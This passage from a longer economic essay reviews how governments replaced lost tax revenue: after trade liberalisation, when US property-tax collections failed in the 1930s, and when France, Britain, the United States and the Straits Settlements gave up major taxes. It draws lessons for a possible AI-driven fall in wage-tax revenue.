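Baunsgaard and Keen (2010), in *Tax revenue and (or?) trade liberalization*, found similar results with a different method. They followed 117 countries over 32 years and estimated how much domestic tax revenue changed when trade-tax revenue changed, rather than looking for large falls. High-income countries clearly recovered what they had lost. Middle-income countries replaced much of the loss immediately and about a dollar for each dollar lost in the long run. Evidence of recovery in low-income countries was weak, and results varied widely among them.

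The low-income result is less clear in other studies. *Tax revenue implications of trade liberalization in low-income countries* (Moller 2016) reviews a study by Waglé that used almost the same method on data from 1982 onwards and found significant long-run replacement in only two of five versions of the calculation. *Trade Liberalization, Exchange Rate Changes, and Tax Revenue in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which covers 22 countries from 1980 to 1996, finds no strong link between freer trade and total tax revenue, but the result depends on how trade policy is measured.

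*Revisiting the Relationship between Trade Liberalization and Taxation* (Arezki, Dama and Rota-Graziosi, 2021) dates each country's opening to trade by policy criteria, such as an average tariff below 40 percent, rather than by revenue. On average, tax revenue was about 0.6 to 0.9 percent of GDP lower once a country had opened to trade. In a separate calculation of the effect over time, the loss was significant in the short term but not in the medium term. These averages are compatible with the episode counts, because countries that recovered fully can offset those that did not.

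### Whether VAT can replace import duties

Economists have long recommended value-added tax as the replacement for import duties. Suppose a product costs 100 on the world market. With a 10 percent tariff, the imported version sells for 110 and the government collects 10. Domestic producers can charge 110 too, but they keep the extra 10. If the government replaces the tariff with a 10 percent consumption tax, the shop price stays at 110 and the government also collects 10 on the domestic version, so its revenue rises.

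The economists Emran and Stiglitz objected that this depends on domestic sellers paying the tax. In a poor country, many of them are small traders not registered with the tax office. After the swap, an unregistered seller can still charge 110 and keep it all, while a registered competitor keeps 100. Business then moves to unregistered sellers, and the government loses revenue on the goods they displace, including imports.

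The strongest evidence in favour of VAT comes from countries that joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *WTO Membership and the Shift to Consumption Taxes*, Buettner and Madzharova (2016) studied 97 mostly developing and formerly communist countries from 1990 to 2011, comparing changes in revenue between those that joined and those that did not. Joining reduced revenue from import duties by 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP, and revenue from consumption taxes rose by more than that.

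Countries adopted VAT and raised more revenue from it before they joined the WTO, often years before their tariff revenue fell. Buettner and Madzharova found no rise in consumption taxes before the accession talks began.

This seems to conflict with the weak replacement that Baunsgaard and Keen found in low-income countries. Close to 60 developing countries introduced VAT between 1986 and 1995, in the middle of the period their study covered. If VAT were enough to make up for lost import duties, replacement should have been stronger.

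Much of the difference may come from timing. Suppose a government raises an extra 1 percent of GDP from VAT in 1995 and cuts its duties by the same amount in 1999. A researcher who starts counting in 1999 will see revenue fall with no replacement, while one who starts in 1994 will see full replacement. Buettner and Madzharova suggest that this is why earlier studies found so little replacement in poor countries, which relied most on duties and so had the most reason to raise other taxes before cutting them.

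Duty revenue is also a flawed measure of trade policy because it changes with the economy. People buy more of everything in a boom, including imports, and less in a slump, so duties and sales taxes rise and fall together. This can hide real replacement, in which one tax rises as the other falls. Baunsgaard and Keen tried to limit the problem by using duty revenue from earlier years, and Buettner and Madzharova avoided it by using the date of WTO membership instead.

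Timing and measurement probably do not explain the whole difference in results, since the losses also differed in size. WTO entrants lost at most about 1 percent of GDP in duties, which is the smallest loss that Cagé and Gadenne count as an episode. A new VAT should replace 1 percent of GDP more easily than 3 percent. The WTO results therefore support the claim that a VAT can cover a modest loss if a government introduces it early, but they are much weaker evidence about large losses.

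Arezki and colleagues reach a conclusion between these positions. They find that countries that already had VAT when they opened to trade still lost revenue, but less than countries without it. In most countries, customs officers collect more than half of VAT at the border, according to a VoxEU column on their research. A government that replaces tariffs with VAT can therefore keep collecting much of the money from the same importers at the same ports, which is one reason VAT helps.

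### Early action or capable governments

Rich countries provide only thin evidence that governments recover if they raise other taxes before they lose the old one. The 2016 version of Cagé and Gadenne's study found that in all three rich-country episodes since 1970, total revenue had risen over the previous three years by at least as much as the government was about to lose. The 2018 version includes only two of these episodes and gives no such figure.

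Early action on this scale preceded only about 7 percent of the 99 episodes, yet total revenue held up in more than half of all the episodes. Most successful governments must therefore have raised other revenue while their duties were falling, not before. Although this strict test misses governments that prepared for longer than three years or covered only part of the loss in advance, early action cannot have been necessary for success.

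Governments that act early may just be more capable. Raising VAT two years before a tariff cut requires registered businesses, trained auditors and a legislature that will pass the law. A government with all of these would probably have replaced the lost revenue even if it had acted later.

Buettner and Madzharova's timing evidence partly addresses this objection. If the countries that joined the WTO had just been better at collecting taxes, their consumption taxes should have been rising faster before the talks began, but they were not. The prospect of losing duties seems to have prompted the reform. However, these countries also completed years of difficult negotiations and rewrote many of their laws, so they may not be typical of countries that lose revenue. Arezki and colleagues' result on VAT has the same weakness, because countries do not adopt VAT at random.

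The case for fiscal capacity starts from why poor countries rely on duties, which is that they are easy to collect. A customs officer has to observe only a few large shipments at a few ports, whereas an income-tax office has to find out what farmers and small shopkeepers earn. Moller cites World Bank estimates that administering trade taxes costs 1 to 3 percent of the revenue they raise, compared with about 5 percent for VAT and 10 percent for personal income tax. A government that gives up duties therefore has to move to taxes that are harder to collect.

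Some countries built that capacity first. Chile introduced an income tax in 1924 and 1925, and its total revenue did not fall when its trade taxes fell from 1927. Britain did something similar in 1842, when it cut tariffs and brought back the income tax it had used during the Napoleonic Wars. Differences between income groups also fit this explanation. Among the countries with 20 years of data since 1970, all the middle-income ones had recovered the lost revenue, but nearly half of the low-income ones had not.

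But Cagé and Gadenne never measure fiscal capacity directly, and the characteristics they measure predict little about which countries lost revenue. Among developing countries since 1970, those whose total revenue fell were about as rich as those whose revenue held up. The two groups were about equally likely to have an IMF loan when the episode began (57 and 56 percent), although such loans often required lower tariffs. The countries whose revenue fell had started with somewhat higher taxes, 18.4 percent of GDP compared with 16.3, so some governments may have let revenue fall because they wanted a smaller state.

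Political systems probably mattered too. Moller studied 35 low-income countries from 1975 to 2006 and found that those becoming more democratic regained about 45 cents of each dollar of lost trade taxes in the long run, while autocracies regained nothing. Voters may accept new taxes more readily from governments they can remove, but more capable states may also be more likely to democratise. Cagé and Gadenne found a difference in the same direction, but it was usually too small to be statistically significant.

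Government capacity explains better than early action which countries eventually recovered the lost revenue. Acting early probably helped mainly the governments that were able to do so. This is a judgement based on the pattern by country income and a few histories, because none of these studies compares equally capable governments that acted at different times.

### What carries over to rich countries

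Rich countries now have tax registers, audited company accounts and electronic records, which most low-income countries lacked when they lost import duties. Nearly all rich countries also have a VAT, which Arezki and colleagues associate with smaller revenue losses. The United States has no VAT, so on this evidence it would find lost revenue harder to replace than Europe would.

The loss of wage taxes could be far larger, though. Trade taxes fell by 2.9 points of GDP in the average episode, from 5.0, while taxes on employees' pay bring in about 14 points across the OECD. The hypothetical country whose labour share fell by ten points lost 3.5 points in labour taxes, close to the average episode, and higher receipts from capital replaced more than half of that. Past episodes give reason to expect that rich countries could manage a loss of this size, but almost none are comparable to losing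 most wage taxes. The largest fall in Cagé and Gadenne's wider set was 13 points of GDP, in Ghana from 1985.

The two rich countries with episodes since 1970 are a poor guide to a loss of that size. They lost about a tenth of their tax revenue over roughly 15 years, while other taxes in rich countries were growing by about 3 points of GDP per decade. Some of that growth came from taxes on pay, which AI could now reduce.

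Governments could also replace import duties with broader taxes, on all consumption and most income, and have employers and shops collect much of the money. Wages are already one of the broadest bases, so a government that loses them may have to rely more on capital income, which is harder to tax. According to the VoxEU column, freer trade reduced corporate tax revenue because competition cut profits and multinational companies found new ways to avoid tax. Price and Suresh expect cheap AI to have a similar effect.

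Lost duties were also easier to recover than lost wage taxes would be. Imports kept coming, so a government in trouble could raise its tariffs again, as Chile did in the early 1980s. According to Moller, Senegal and Bangladesh partly reversed their tariff cuts in the late 1980s after losing revenue. If AI shrank wage income, raising the tax rate on wages would not restore the lost income.

Countries joining the WTO also knew in advance what tariffs they could charge, because they negotiated a legally binding list of maximum tariffs for each product. Many had to apply it from the day they joined. Their consumption taxes began to rise only once talks were under way, even though the general move towards freer trade had been visible for years. Governments facing AI have no such list and no date. If they behave like the WTO entrants, they will not introduce new taxes on the strength of forecasts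 of a falling labour share alone.

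## Comparing American states after the property-tax collapse of the 1930s

American states, like the countries that joined the WTO, brought in new taxes only under pressure. None of the 48 states had a general sales tax in 1929. By the end of 1937, 28 had introduced one, 25 of them between 1932 and 1935, after unpaid property tax had left cities, counties and school districts short of money. The states shared a currency and a federal government, but their incomes fell by very different amounts, so economists can compare them more cleanly than they can compare countries.

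### Why people stopped paying

Unlike income tax, a property-tax bill does not fall when the owner's income does. Bird, who directed municipal research at the business-information firm Dun and Bradstreet, writes in *Extent and Distribution of Urban Tax Delinquency* that officials in most American cities added up their other revenue and then set the property tax to cover the rest of the budget. Real income per person fell by about 30 percent between 1929 and 1932, while property-tax bills came down much more slowly. The encyclopedia article *Taxpayers Leagues* reports that taxes of all kinds rose from 11.6 percent of national income in 1921 to 21.1 percent in 1932, and that most of the increase was local.

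Local governments got about two-thirds of their own tax revenue from property (Coen-Pirani and Wooley 2017, *Fiscal Centralization*). Bird collected records from 150 cities with more than 50,000 people. In the median city, the share of the year's property tax still unpaid at year-end rose from 10 percent in 1930 to 26 percent in 1933. In 1933, the share was 5 percent in San Francisco and 64 percent in Atlantic City.

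Cities eventually collected most of this money. By the close of 1935, the median city was owed only 7 percent of its 1933 tax and 4 percent of its 1932 tax. In the meantime, though, they had to pay staff and lenders, and many had borrowed against taxes they expected to collect. New York owed a quarter of a billion dollars in such operating debt at the end of 1933. Old debts also forced cuts. NBER's *Municipal Debt and Public Services During the Great Depression* (2025) summarises a study of more than 700 cities by the economist Pawel Janas, in which heavily indebted cities cut services by 3 to 7 percentage points more than lightly indebted ones, and capital spending by 15 points more.

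The word "collapse" fits the worst-hit places better than the average one. *Debt and taxes* (2020), a study of large cities, concludes that municipal budgets on the whole came through the Depression well, though many suffered greatly. Some of the damage lasted. Dray, in *Tax compliance in a crisis*, found that cities with high rates of tax non-payment in 1929–33 ended the Depression with about 5 percent less taxable property, tax revenue and spending than cities with low rates.

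Local governments could seize a property and sell it to recover unpaid tax, but few people were buying. In Missouri, the proceeds from foreclosed land barely covered the cost of the lawsuits, according to Hammar's *Land Tax Delinquency in Missouri*. Some owners refused to pay in protest. A tax strike in Chicago had 30,000 paid-up members at its height in 1933, according to Reason's *The Forgotten Tax Rebels of the Great Depression*.

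### A model of default

Coen-Pirani and Wooley describe a household that weighs what it could buy with its tax money against the cost of not paying. An extra dollar is worth more to a household that has little left, and in their model its value is 1 divided by the money remaining after property tax. Each unpaid dollar also has a cost, κ (kappa), which stands for social stigma and the risk of losing the home. The household holds back tax until the two are equal, which happens when it has 1/κ dollars left. So

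property tax collected = household income − 1/κ

as long as this is less than the bill.

Suppose a household earns $2,000, owes $200 in property tax, and has a κ of 1/1,700, so that it insists on keeping $1,700. It pays in full. If its income falls by 10 percent to $1,800, it pays only $100, half of what it owes. At $1,700 it pays nothing. Raising the bill doesn't help, because a household with $1,800 pays $100 whether it owes $200 or $300. (Coen-Pirani and Wooley interpret a half-paid bill as half of homeowners paying nothing.)

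A sales tax avoids this problem in the model because nobody can default on it. Shoppers pay a few cents at a time and the shopkeeper passes the money on. Relatively few shops made most of the sales, so a state could collect the tax for 2 to 4 percent of the proceeds, but it was too expensive for a single town to run. The model also assumes that local governments turn money into services more efficiently than states do. A community therefore relies on property tax while incomes are high and adds a state sales tax once incomes fall below a threshold.

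The evidence only partly fits this account. Dray found more non-payment where incomes were lower, as the model predicts, and also in years when cities elected a mayor. But he found no link with the tax rate, although the model predicts that a higher bill leads to a larger unpaid share. The owners in default were also often not households that were keeping their money for food. In Westchester County, north of New York City, 50,521 of the 63,494 properties behind on their 1933 taxes were vacant land, according to a survey that Bird cites. Bird blames much of the crisis on property speculation, and also blames poor collection. By 1935, 26 of the 150 cities he studied were collecting a larger share of the year's tax on time than in 1930. Most of the 26 were helped by changes such as quarterly payments, earlier bills and regular sales of property in default.

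The model is still useful as a warning about replacements for wage taxes. If AI reduced wages and a government raised annual taxes on homes in response, many households would owe a fixed bill just as their income fell.

### How many states adopted a sales tax

Published counts of the states that adopted the tax range from 22 to 28, mainly because some include taxes that soon lapsed. Coen-Pirani and Wooley count 28 adopters, 23 of which kept the tax beyond 1942 (all but Idaho, Kentucky, Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania). Gillitzer (2015), in *Do Output Contractions Cause Investment in Fiscal Capacity?*, also counts 28, but his list differs slightly. He counts 22 lasting taxes and six temporary ones, adding New Jersey to the five states above.

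The 23rd lasting tax is almost certainly Indiana's. Emanuel counts 22 in *When Did Your State Adopt Its Sales Tax?*, leaving Indiana out because its 1933 tax fell on gross income and was not comparable to a retail sales tax. Mikesell (2019) gives 22 plus Hawaii, which was not yet a state, in *Reversing 85 Years of Bad State Retail Sales Tax Policy*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Show Changes in Sources of State Tax Revenue Over 123 Years* gives 25 without naming them. Adding Indiana and Hawaii to the 22 makes only 24, so the Bureau may have included one of the temporary taxes or miscounted. For most purposes, the useful numbers are 28 attempts and 22 lasting taxes.

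### Harder-hit states were likelier to adopt

Gillitzer groups the states by how far real income per person fell between 1929 and 1933.

| Fall in income, 1929–33 | Number of states | Share that introduced a sales tax in the 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 percent | 8 | 30 percent |
| 20 to 30 percent | 21 | 50 percent |
| 30 to 40 percent | 15 | 70 percent |
| More than 40 percent | 4 | 100 percent |

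Coen-Pirani and Wooley find the same pattern for 1929–32. A state whose income fell by about 10 percentage points more than another's was 26 points more likely to adopt a sales tax. The figure drops to 17 points after they account for party control, limits on state borrowing, income before the slump, and whether the state was in the South. Using the fall in factory employment instead of income gives a similar result. Eight states also capped the total property-tax rate that local governments could charge, and these caps were more likely where incomes had fallen most.

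The harder-hit states also centralised more. Between 1932 and 1942, state governments' share of all state and local revenue rose by 23 points on average, and Coen-Pirani and Wooley attribute a little over a third of the rise to the fall in incomes. Sales and gross-receipts taxes grew from about 6 percent of state and local revenue in 1927 to 18 percent in 1940. Compared with states that never had a sales tax, the state's share rose by 10 points more in states that kept theirs and 3 points more in states that dropped it. South Dakota was an exception: it had a severe slump and a sales tax but centralised little. Coen-Pirani and Wooley suggest that people in thinly populated states made their own goods or traded informally, so much of their consumption went untaxed.

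Gillitzer found no significant difference between states that adopted a sales tax and other states in the growth of tax revenue per person from 1932 to 1937. States without a sales tax raised the money in other ways. The comparison therefore explains which states chose a sales tax, but it is not evidence that they replaced more of the lost revenue than the others did.

### Base broadening as a rival explanation

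Gillitzer's explanation for the new taxes does not involve default. A tax changes what people buy, and the resulting loss to the economy grows with the square of the tax rate. Taxing many things lightly therefore does less harm than taxing a few things heavily, but setting up a broad tax has a one-off cost.

Suppose a state needs $4 from every $100 of income. It can tax a narrow base of $20 at 20 percent or a broad base of $50 at 8 percent. The economic loss from a tax is roughly half the base times the square of the rate, or 40 cents for the narrow tax and 16 cents for the broad one, so broadening saves 24 cents. Now income and both bases fall by 30 percent, but the state still needs $4. The rates rise to about 29 and 11 percent, and broadening saves 34 cents. If setting up the broad tax costs 30 cents, a government that looks only at the current year will do it only after income falls.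 States could have borrowed to spread the burden over time, but 33 of them needed a constitutional amendment or a referendum to issue debt.

Both explanations predict that harder-hit states will adopt sales taxes, so neither the pattern in the table nor the data on property values shows which is correct. Of the 27 states where assessed property values fell between 1929 and 1937, 17 had a sales tax in 1937, compared with 2 of the 16 where values rose.

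The two explanations differ on what should happen after a recovery. In Coen-Pirani and Wooley's model, the sales tax disappears once incomes return to their old level, because default is no longer a problem and local taxes are more efficient. They acknowledge that the model does not explain why sales taxes persisted. Gillitzer's explanation accounts for this better, since a government that has already paid the set-up cost has less reason to go back. But property tax brought in only about a quarter of state governments' own tax revenue before the slump, so a theory about strain on state budgets does not explain why states took over so much of what local governments had been paying for. Default and the revolt against property tax probably explain why the change began and why money moved to the states, and set-up costs are part of why it lasted.

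### The limits of a comparison across 48 states

The timing supports a causal link, because incomes fell before the states acted. Coen-Pirani and Wooley's result also holds when they compare states only within the same broad region. This matters because the Northeast had the mildest slump and ended up with almost no lasting sales taxes, possibly in part because of its politics or industries.

The comparison covers only 48 states, and they did not decide independently. Mikesell writes that they copied the early sales taxes, so the evidence amounts to fewer than 48 separate cases. Incomes fell by more than 40 percent in only four states, so the 100 percent adoption rate in that group could easily be lower in another slump. The comparison also cannot measure influences that reached every state at once, such as the repeal of Prohibition, which let them all tax alcohol.

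Every state received federal aid, but the amounts varied widely. Coen-Pirani and Wooley found that states with more aid centralised less. Because aid may have gone to the states in most distress, they used only the differences in aid that they could trace to a state's importance in the 1936 election or to its land area. They infer that unconditional aid let states put off raising taxes. They disagree with an older view that President Roosevelt's New Deal caused the centralisation because many federal grants required states to put up money of their own. About half of the adopters, they object, acted in 1932 and 1933, when the New Deal had barely begun.

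One decade can't show what a new tax does in the long run. *Broadening State Capacity* follows the introduction of state income taxes from 1900 to 2008 and finds that revenue per person rose permanently. Total revenue rose only for a while, because many people moved to states without an income tax.

### Wyoming's emergency tax

In Wyoming, a temporary tax outlived the emergency that prompted it. The farm economy had been depressed since the early 1920s, and by 1933 one in five residents depended on poor relief, which counties and towns administered. Roberts's *Wyoming Adopts the Sales Tax* reports that a special session of the legislature that December rejected a 2 percent tax on gross receipts, which one opponent called a "levy on human misery", by 37 votes to 22. It then rejected an income tax by 36 to 24.

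By the 1935 session, farmers and businesses supported a sales tax. Organised labour still wanted an income tax, but a Communist spokesman also testified for it, which frightened off more moderate supporters. Legislators also passed a bill to legalise and tax gambling, but Governor Leslie Miller vetoed it. He told them that a sales tax was "the only way out". The sales tax's sponsors exempted services and farm commodities and promised that the tax would be temporary, and the House passed it by 35 to 19. The Emergency Sales Tax Act charged 2 percent on retail sales, set aside $500,000 for relief, and was to expire on 31 March 1937.

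In 1937 the legislature renewed the tax with more exemptions, and the House backed it 40 to 16, a wider margin than during the emergency. The House rejected an income tax 39 to 17, although Miller now wanted one alongside the sales tax. A third act in 1939 made the sales tax permanent, and it remains in essentially that form today, according to the Wyoming Almanac's *Temporary Emergency Sales Tax Act*. Renewal was easier because the state had come to depend on the money, the exemptions had satisfied some opponents, and ending the tax would have meant finding another.

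A tax designed in a hurry tends to keep its original flaws. Mikesell traces two weaknesses of today's sales taxes to the 1930s. States left out most services because they doubted they could check small service businesses, and they taxed the tools and equipment firms buy, which adds hidden tax to the price of other goods. In 2018 only four states taxed services as broadly as goods, although services make up a much larger share of consumption than they did in the 1930s.

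### Who paid, and who gained power

Sales taxes moved some of the burden from property owners to people who owned little. In 1939, Americans with incomes under $500 paid 20.6 percent of their income in consumption taxes of all kinds, compared with 16.2 percent for those with $1,000 to $1,500, according to *Distribution of the Consumption Tax Load*. Most sales-tax rates were 2 or 3 percent, so even a family that spent its whole income on taxed goods would have paid only about 3 percent of it in sales tax. Half of the 28 states that adopted a sales tax also introduced an income tax in the 1930s, partly to answer the complaint that sales taxes fell hardest on the poor.

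Local governments lost some of their independence as states paid for more of the schools. In 1929, local governments provided 83 percent of school funding and states provided 17 percent. The states' share rose to 30 percent in 1939 and 40 percent in 1949. Most of the new money went to local school boards as grants, so the boards kept running the schools, but states later attached conditions to the grants. Coen-Pirani and Wooley cite evidence that schools get poorer results for their money as the state's share of funding rises. However, a state can move money from towns that still have taxpayers to towns that do not, which towns cannot do themselves.

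The federal government grew even faster. Its share of all non-defence public spending rose from about 27 percent in 1927 to almost 45 percent in 1940, while the local share fell from 54 to 31 percent. Control over spending moved towards the governments that could still raise money. If profits replaced wages as a main tax base, cities and states would again be at a disadvantage, because profits are far easier to move across their borders than houses are.

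## Taxes that governments abolished by choice: four national histories

Wyoming's legislators brought in a sales tax because the property tax was failing. Governments have also given up taxes that still worked, because they thought them unjust, bad for trade or immoral. France did this after 1789, Britain in 1842 and the United States when it banned liquor. The Straits Settlements, a British colony that included Singapore, Penang and Malacca, prepared to do it in the 1920s, when opium was its largest source of revenue. The four cases differ in whether the replacement existed before the old tax ended.

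Single histories are good evidence of the order of events, and often of motive, because ministers and legislators recorded what they were trying to do. They can't show how often the same sequence leads to the same result. Historians remember these four because something dramatic happened, so a country that quietly replaced one tax with another would be missing. The counts of lost import duties are better evidence of frequency.

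### France: abolition first

By 1788 debt payments made up about half of the French king's spending. To find more money, he summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had not met since 1614. In June 1789 the commoners' deputies renamed themselves the National Assembly and declared the existing taxes illegal because the nation had never agreed to them. They asked people to keep paying in the meantime, but many did not. Over the next two years the Assembly abolished the salt tax, the tithe, most excises, the tobacco monopoly and the duties that towns charged on goods at their gates.

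It also approved new taxes, mainly one on land that was to start in 1791. But some 40,000 local councils had to draw up the lists of who owed what, most of them for the first time, so the money came in late, and the old taxes had ended before the new ones raised much.

The Assembly filled the gap with the property of the Church, which owned a little under a tenth of French land. The economist Louis Rouanet explains in the Mercatus Center's *Bryan Cutsinger and Louis Rouanet on the Politics and Dynamics of Hyperinflation* that the state had nationalised the land but could not sell it quickly enough to meet payments already due. From December 1789 it therefore issued assignats, notes that holders could use to buy the land. The Assembly meant to burn the notes it received as payment, so that fewer would remain in circulation as the land was sold.

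That might have worked for a single issue, but the Assembly kept printing assignats to pay for ordinary spending and, after April 1792, a war. In mid-1792 an assignat was still worth more than half its face value. By February 1796, when the government destroyed the printing plates, it was worth less than 1 percent of face value. *Macroeconomic Features of the French Revolution* (Sargent and Velde 1995) traces the path from the old regime's debts through a series of monetary experiments to hyperinflation.

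It is hard to say how much of this came from abolishing taxes in the wrong order. Rouanet attributes the collapse of revenue to the chaos of the Revolution's first months, which means that the Assembly was partly abolishing taxes that people had already stopped paying. It could hardly have kept collecting the salt tax until the land tax was ready. The war then did at least as much damage as the gap between the old taxes and the new ones.

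The French case does show what can happen when a government abolishes a tax before its replacement brings in revenue and cannot borrow in the meantime. QuantEcon's *Inflation During French Revolution*, a lecture that draws on Sargent and Velde, sets out a model by the economist Robert Barro in which a government pays for a temporary surge in spending mostly with debt, and raises taxes only enough to service it. By the same reasoning, a state with good credit can borrow to cover a temporary loss of revenue between two taxes. The French state had summoned the Estates General because its credit had run out, so it printed money instead.

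The replacement was also incomplete. The revolutionaries had hoped to fund the state mainly through direct taxes, but their successors could not, and Napoleon's government brought back excises in 1804, a salt tax in 1806 and the tobacco monopoly in 1810.

### Britain: income tax first, then lower duties

Sir Robert Peel became prime minister in 1841 after several years of budget deficits. In March 1842 he proposed a three-year income tax of seven pence in the pound, or about 3 percent, on incomes above £150 a year. The same budget cut import duties on about 750 of the roughly 1,200 articles in the tariff. Parliament passed the income tax, which was to replace the lost duties, in June and the new tariff a few weeks later.

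Peel's tax was a revival, so the closeness of the dates is misleading. William Pitt had introduced an income tax in 1799 to pay for the war against France, and it raised around £15 million a year by the time Parliament ended it in 1816. The 1842 act copied most of the wartime rules, including collection at source, under which a tenant, for example, took the tax out of the rent before paying the landlord. Peel therefore had a tested design and could count on the money with some confidence. He expected about £3.7 million and got about £5 million.

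The surplus gave him room to renew the tax in 1845 and cut more duties. Customs revenue fell proportionally less than the duties because people bought more when prices fell, and it was still above £20 million a year in the early 1850s. The income tax therefore had to cover only a modest loss, so Britain is an easy test of the idea that it helps to introduce a new tax before cutting old ones.

Like Wyoming's emergency sales tax, Britain's temporary income tax never ended. In 1853 William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, announced a schedule for abolishing it by 1860. Britain entered the Crimean War the following year and doubled the rate.

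### The United States: a war tax and the ban on liquor

Before the First World War, the US federal government got most of its revenue from customs duties and liquor taxes. Liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue for several decades, according to Boudreaux and Pritchard in *The Price of Prohibition*. Abraham Lincoln's government introduced the liquor tax to help pay for the Civil War and, according to the Heinz History Center, it was never removed. By 1910 it raised more than $200 million a year. Campaigners had been calling for a ban on alcohol since the mid-nineteenth century, but a national ban meant giving up the second-largest federal tax.

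The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 allowed Congress to tax incomes. According to Boudreaux and Pritchard's figures, the new tax brought in far less than the older taxes for four years and overtook them only after the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. Bishop-Henchman's *How Taxes Enabled Alcohol Prohibition and Also Led to Its Repeal* repeats the common account that the amendment let the government ban alcohol without losing revenue, which is too simple given these figures.

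| Fiscal year (ending 30 June) | Income and profits taxes, $ million | Customs duties and liquor taxes, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 35 | 549 |
| 1914 | 71 | 519 |
| 1916 | 125 | 461 |
| 1917 | 360 | 510 |
| 1918 | 2,314 | 624 |
| 1919 | 3,019 | 668 |
| 1920 | 3,945 | 463 |

Income and profits taxes rose from about 16 percent of federal revenue in 1916 to about twice that in 1917 and almost two-thirds in 1918. The War Revenue Act of October 1917 caused the increase. Congress expected it to raise $2.5 billion a year, and it raised more than $2.3 billion in 1918.

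Congress sent the Prohibition amendment to the states in December 1917, two months after that act. The replacement taxes were already law, but most of the new money was not due until June 1918. The government had collected it by the time enough states ratified the amendment in January 1919, a year before the constitutional ban took effect. Between fiscal 1919 and 1920, receipts from customs and liquor together fell by $205 million, while receipts from income and profits taxes rose by $926 million. Customs duties were rising, so the loss on liquor alone was larger.

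Boudreaux and Pritchard go further and argue that revenue decided the votes for both Prohibition and its repeal. They work in public-choice theory, which explains politics by the self-interest of politicians. Politicians win votes by backing the causes of organised groups and by having money to spend. Banning liquor pleased the temperance movement but cost a third of the budget. Once the income tax was certain to bring in billions, that loss became trivial and Congress could afford the ban.

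The voting record supports a weaker version of this. In December 1914, when the income tax raised $71 million a year, the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 for a Prohibition amendment. That fell short of the two-thirds an amendment needs, but just over half of those voting were willing to lose the liquor tax with no replacement in sight. The Senate approved the later amendment by 65 to 20 on 1 August 1917, two months before the War Revenue Act passed, though senators were already working on that bill. The House approved it in December by 282 to 128, only eight votes more than it needed.

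With a margin that thin, any of several things could have been decisive. About half the states had banned alcohol by 1917. Most brewers were of German descent, and the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for the ban, used wartime feeling against Germans to portray drinking as un-American, Bishop-Henchman notes. The government also wanted to save grain for food. The war caused both the surge in income tax and much of the surge in support for Prohibition, so their timing is weak evidence that one caused the other. The revenue theory also doesn't easily explain why state legislatures ratified the amendment by large majorities, since many states stood to lose liquor licence fees and none had a claim on the federal income tax. The income tax removed an obstacle to Prohibition but probably did not motivate it.

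Repeal fits the theory better. Income-tax receipts fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1933 after adjusting for falling prices, and by nearly 70 percent in current dollars, the figure that Boudreaux (2023) uses in *One Good Outcome of the Great Depression*. Total federal receipts fell by 42 percent between 1930 and 1932, also adjusted for prices.

The fall was so steep because the tax rested on company profits and high incomes, which both shrink faster than wages in a slump. Mean family income in 1935–36 was $1,784, and a single worker earning less than $2,000 paid nothing. Profit taxes are one of the obvious replacements for wage taxes, but a government that made this switch might collect the same amount in an average year and far less in a bad one.

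Several supporters of repeal said openly that they wanted the tax revenue from liquor. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". Jouett Shouse, who led the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, predicted that it would raise at least a billion dollars in additional tax. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House admitted in 1934 that without the revenue argument repeal would have taken at least another ten years. In March 1933, a month after Congress proposed the repeal amendment, Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that allowed the sale of weak beer and taxed it. Full repeal followed in December.

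Boudreaux and Pritchard also dispute the usual explanation that Prohibition failed because people ignored it. They point out that laws everybody ignores can stay on the books for decades, as unenforced adultery laws still did in several states in 1994. Congress could have let people drink by no longer funding enforcement, but it could not tax liquor openly while the Constitution banned it.

This argument is clever, but Prohibition, unlike an adultery law, had closed an industry, the fifth-largest in the country. In the Depression, people wanted the jobs back as well as the tax, and marchers at "Beer for Taxation" parades in Detroit and New York asked for both. Jobs and tax revenue collapsed in the same months, so we can't use timing to separate their effects. The House leader's remark is also ambiguous, since it can mean that Congress wanted money or that people who already wanted repeal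 had found an argument that persuaded their colleagues.

Boudreaux and Pritchard's own tables also suggest that Congress had other ways to raise money. In 1930 dollars, receipts from everything except the income tax rose from $1.06 billion in 1932 to $1.61 billion in 1933, after Congress enacted many new excises. Liquor made up only 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933, so little of that increase came from beer. Repeal was perhaps the only popular way to replace the lost revenue.

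Liquor taxes were only a partial replacement. They rose to 9 percent of federal revenue in 1934 and 13 percent in 1936, well below their old share, and through 1937 they stayed far below Shouse's billion dollars. Some of the benefit went to taxpayers with net incomes of $20,000 or less, whose effective income-tax rates fell from 1934. For a single person on $2,000 to $3,000, the rate went from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. Trade unions and rich industrialists such as Pierre du Pont had backed repeal partly in the hope of such a cut, but the industrialists did not get one.

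Still, the federal government rebuilt a large tax within a year because people had kept buying liquor, just as Chile was still importing goods when it raised its tariffs again.

### How war made the income tax

Britain and the United States both replaced the revenue they gave up with an income tax that a war had created and that neither government had designed for that purpose. The United States had also levied an income tax during the Civil War but let it lapse in 1872. Congress passed a peacetime income tax in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down within a year, and overcoming that ruling took a constitutional amendment.

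Even the tax of 1917 did not reach most American workers, who paid no federal income tax through the 1930s. With the Second World War, the number of people paying it grew from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and in 1943 Congress made employers withhold it from pay. The broad tax on wages that AI might erode took its present form in those years.

Wars make it easier to raise taxes. Governments need money at once, refusing to pay looks disloyal, and people accept rates they would otherwise resist because the war seems temporary. Spending falls afterwards, but the tax office and its lists of taxpayers remain, so a peacetime government can drop an old tax with little difficulty.

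Governments have also introduced new taxes without a war. Chile introduced its income tax in peacetime in the 1920s, and the American states adopted sales taxes during a slump. As in the wartime cases, voters could see an emergency, except perhaps in Chile. A slow fall in labour's share of income would not create such a visible emergency.

### The Straits Settlements: saving for the loss of opium revenue

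The Straits Settlements tried to prepare for the loss of its opium revenue before it happened and without an emergency. The colony's government had a monopoly on the sale of opium, mostly to Chinese labourers. In the early 1920s the drug supplied 55 percent of its total revenue, according to *The Sticky Problem of Opium Revenue* (2020), an essay drawn from the political scientist Diana Kim's book *Empires of Vice*.

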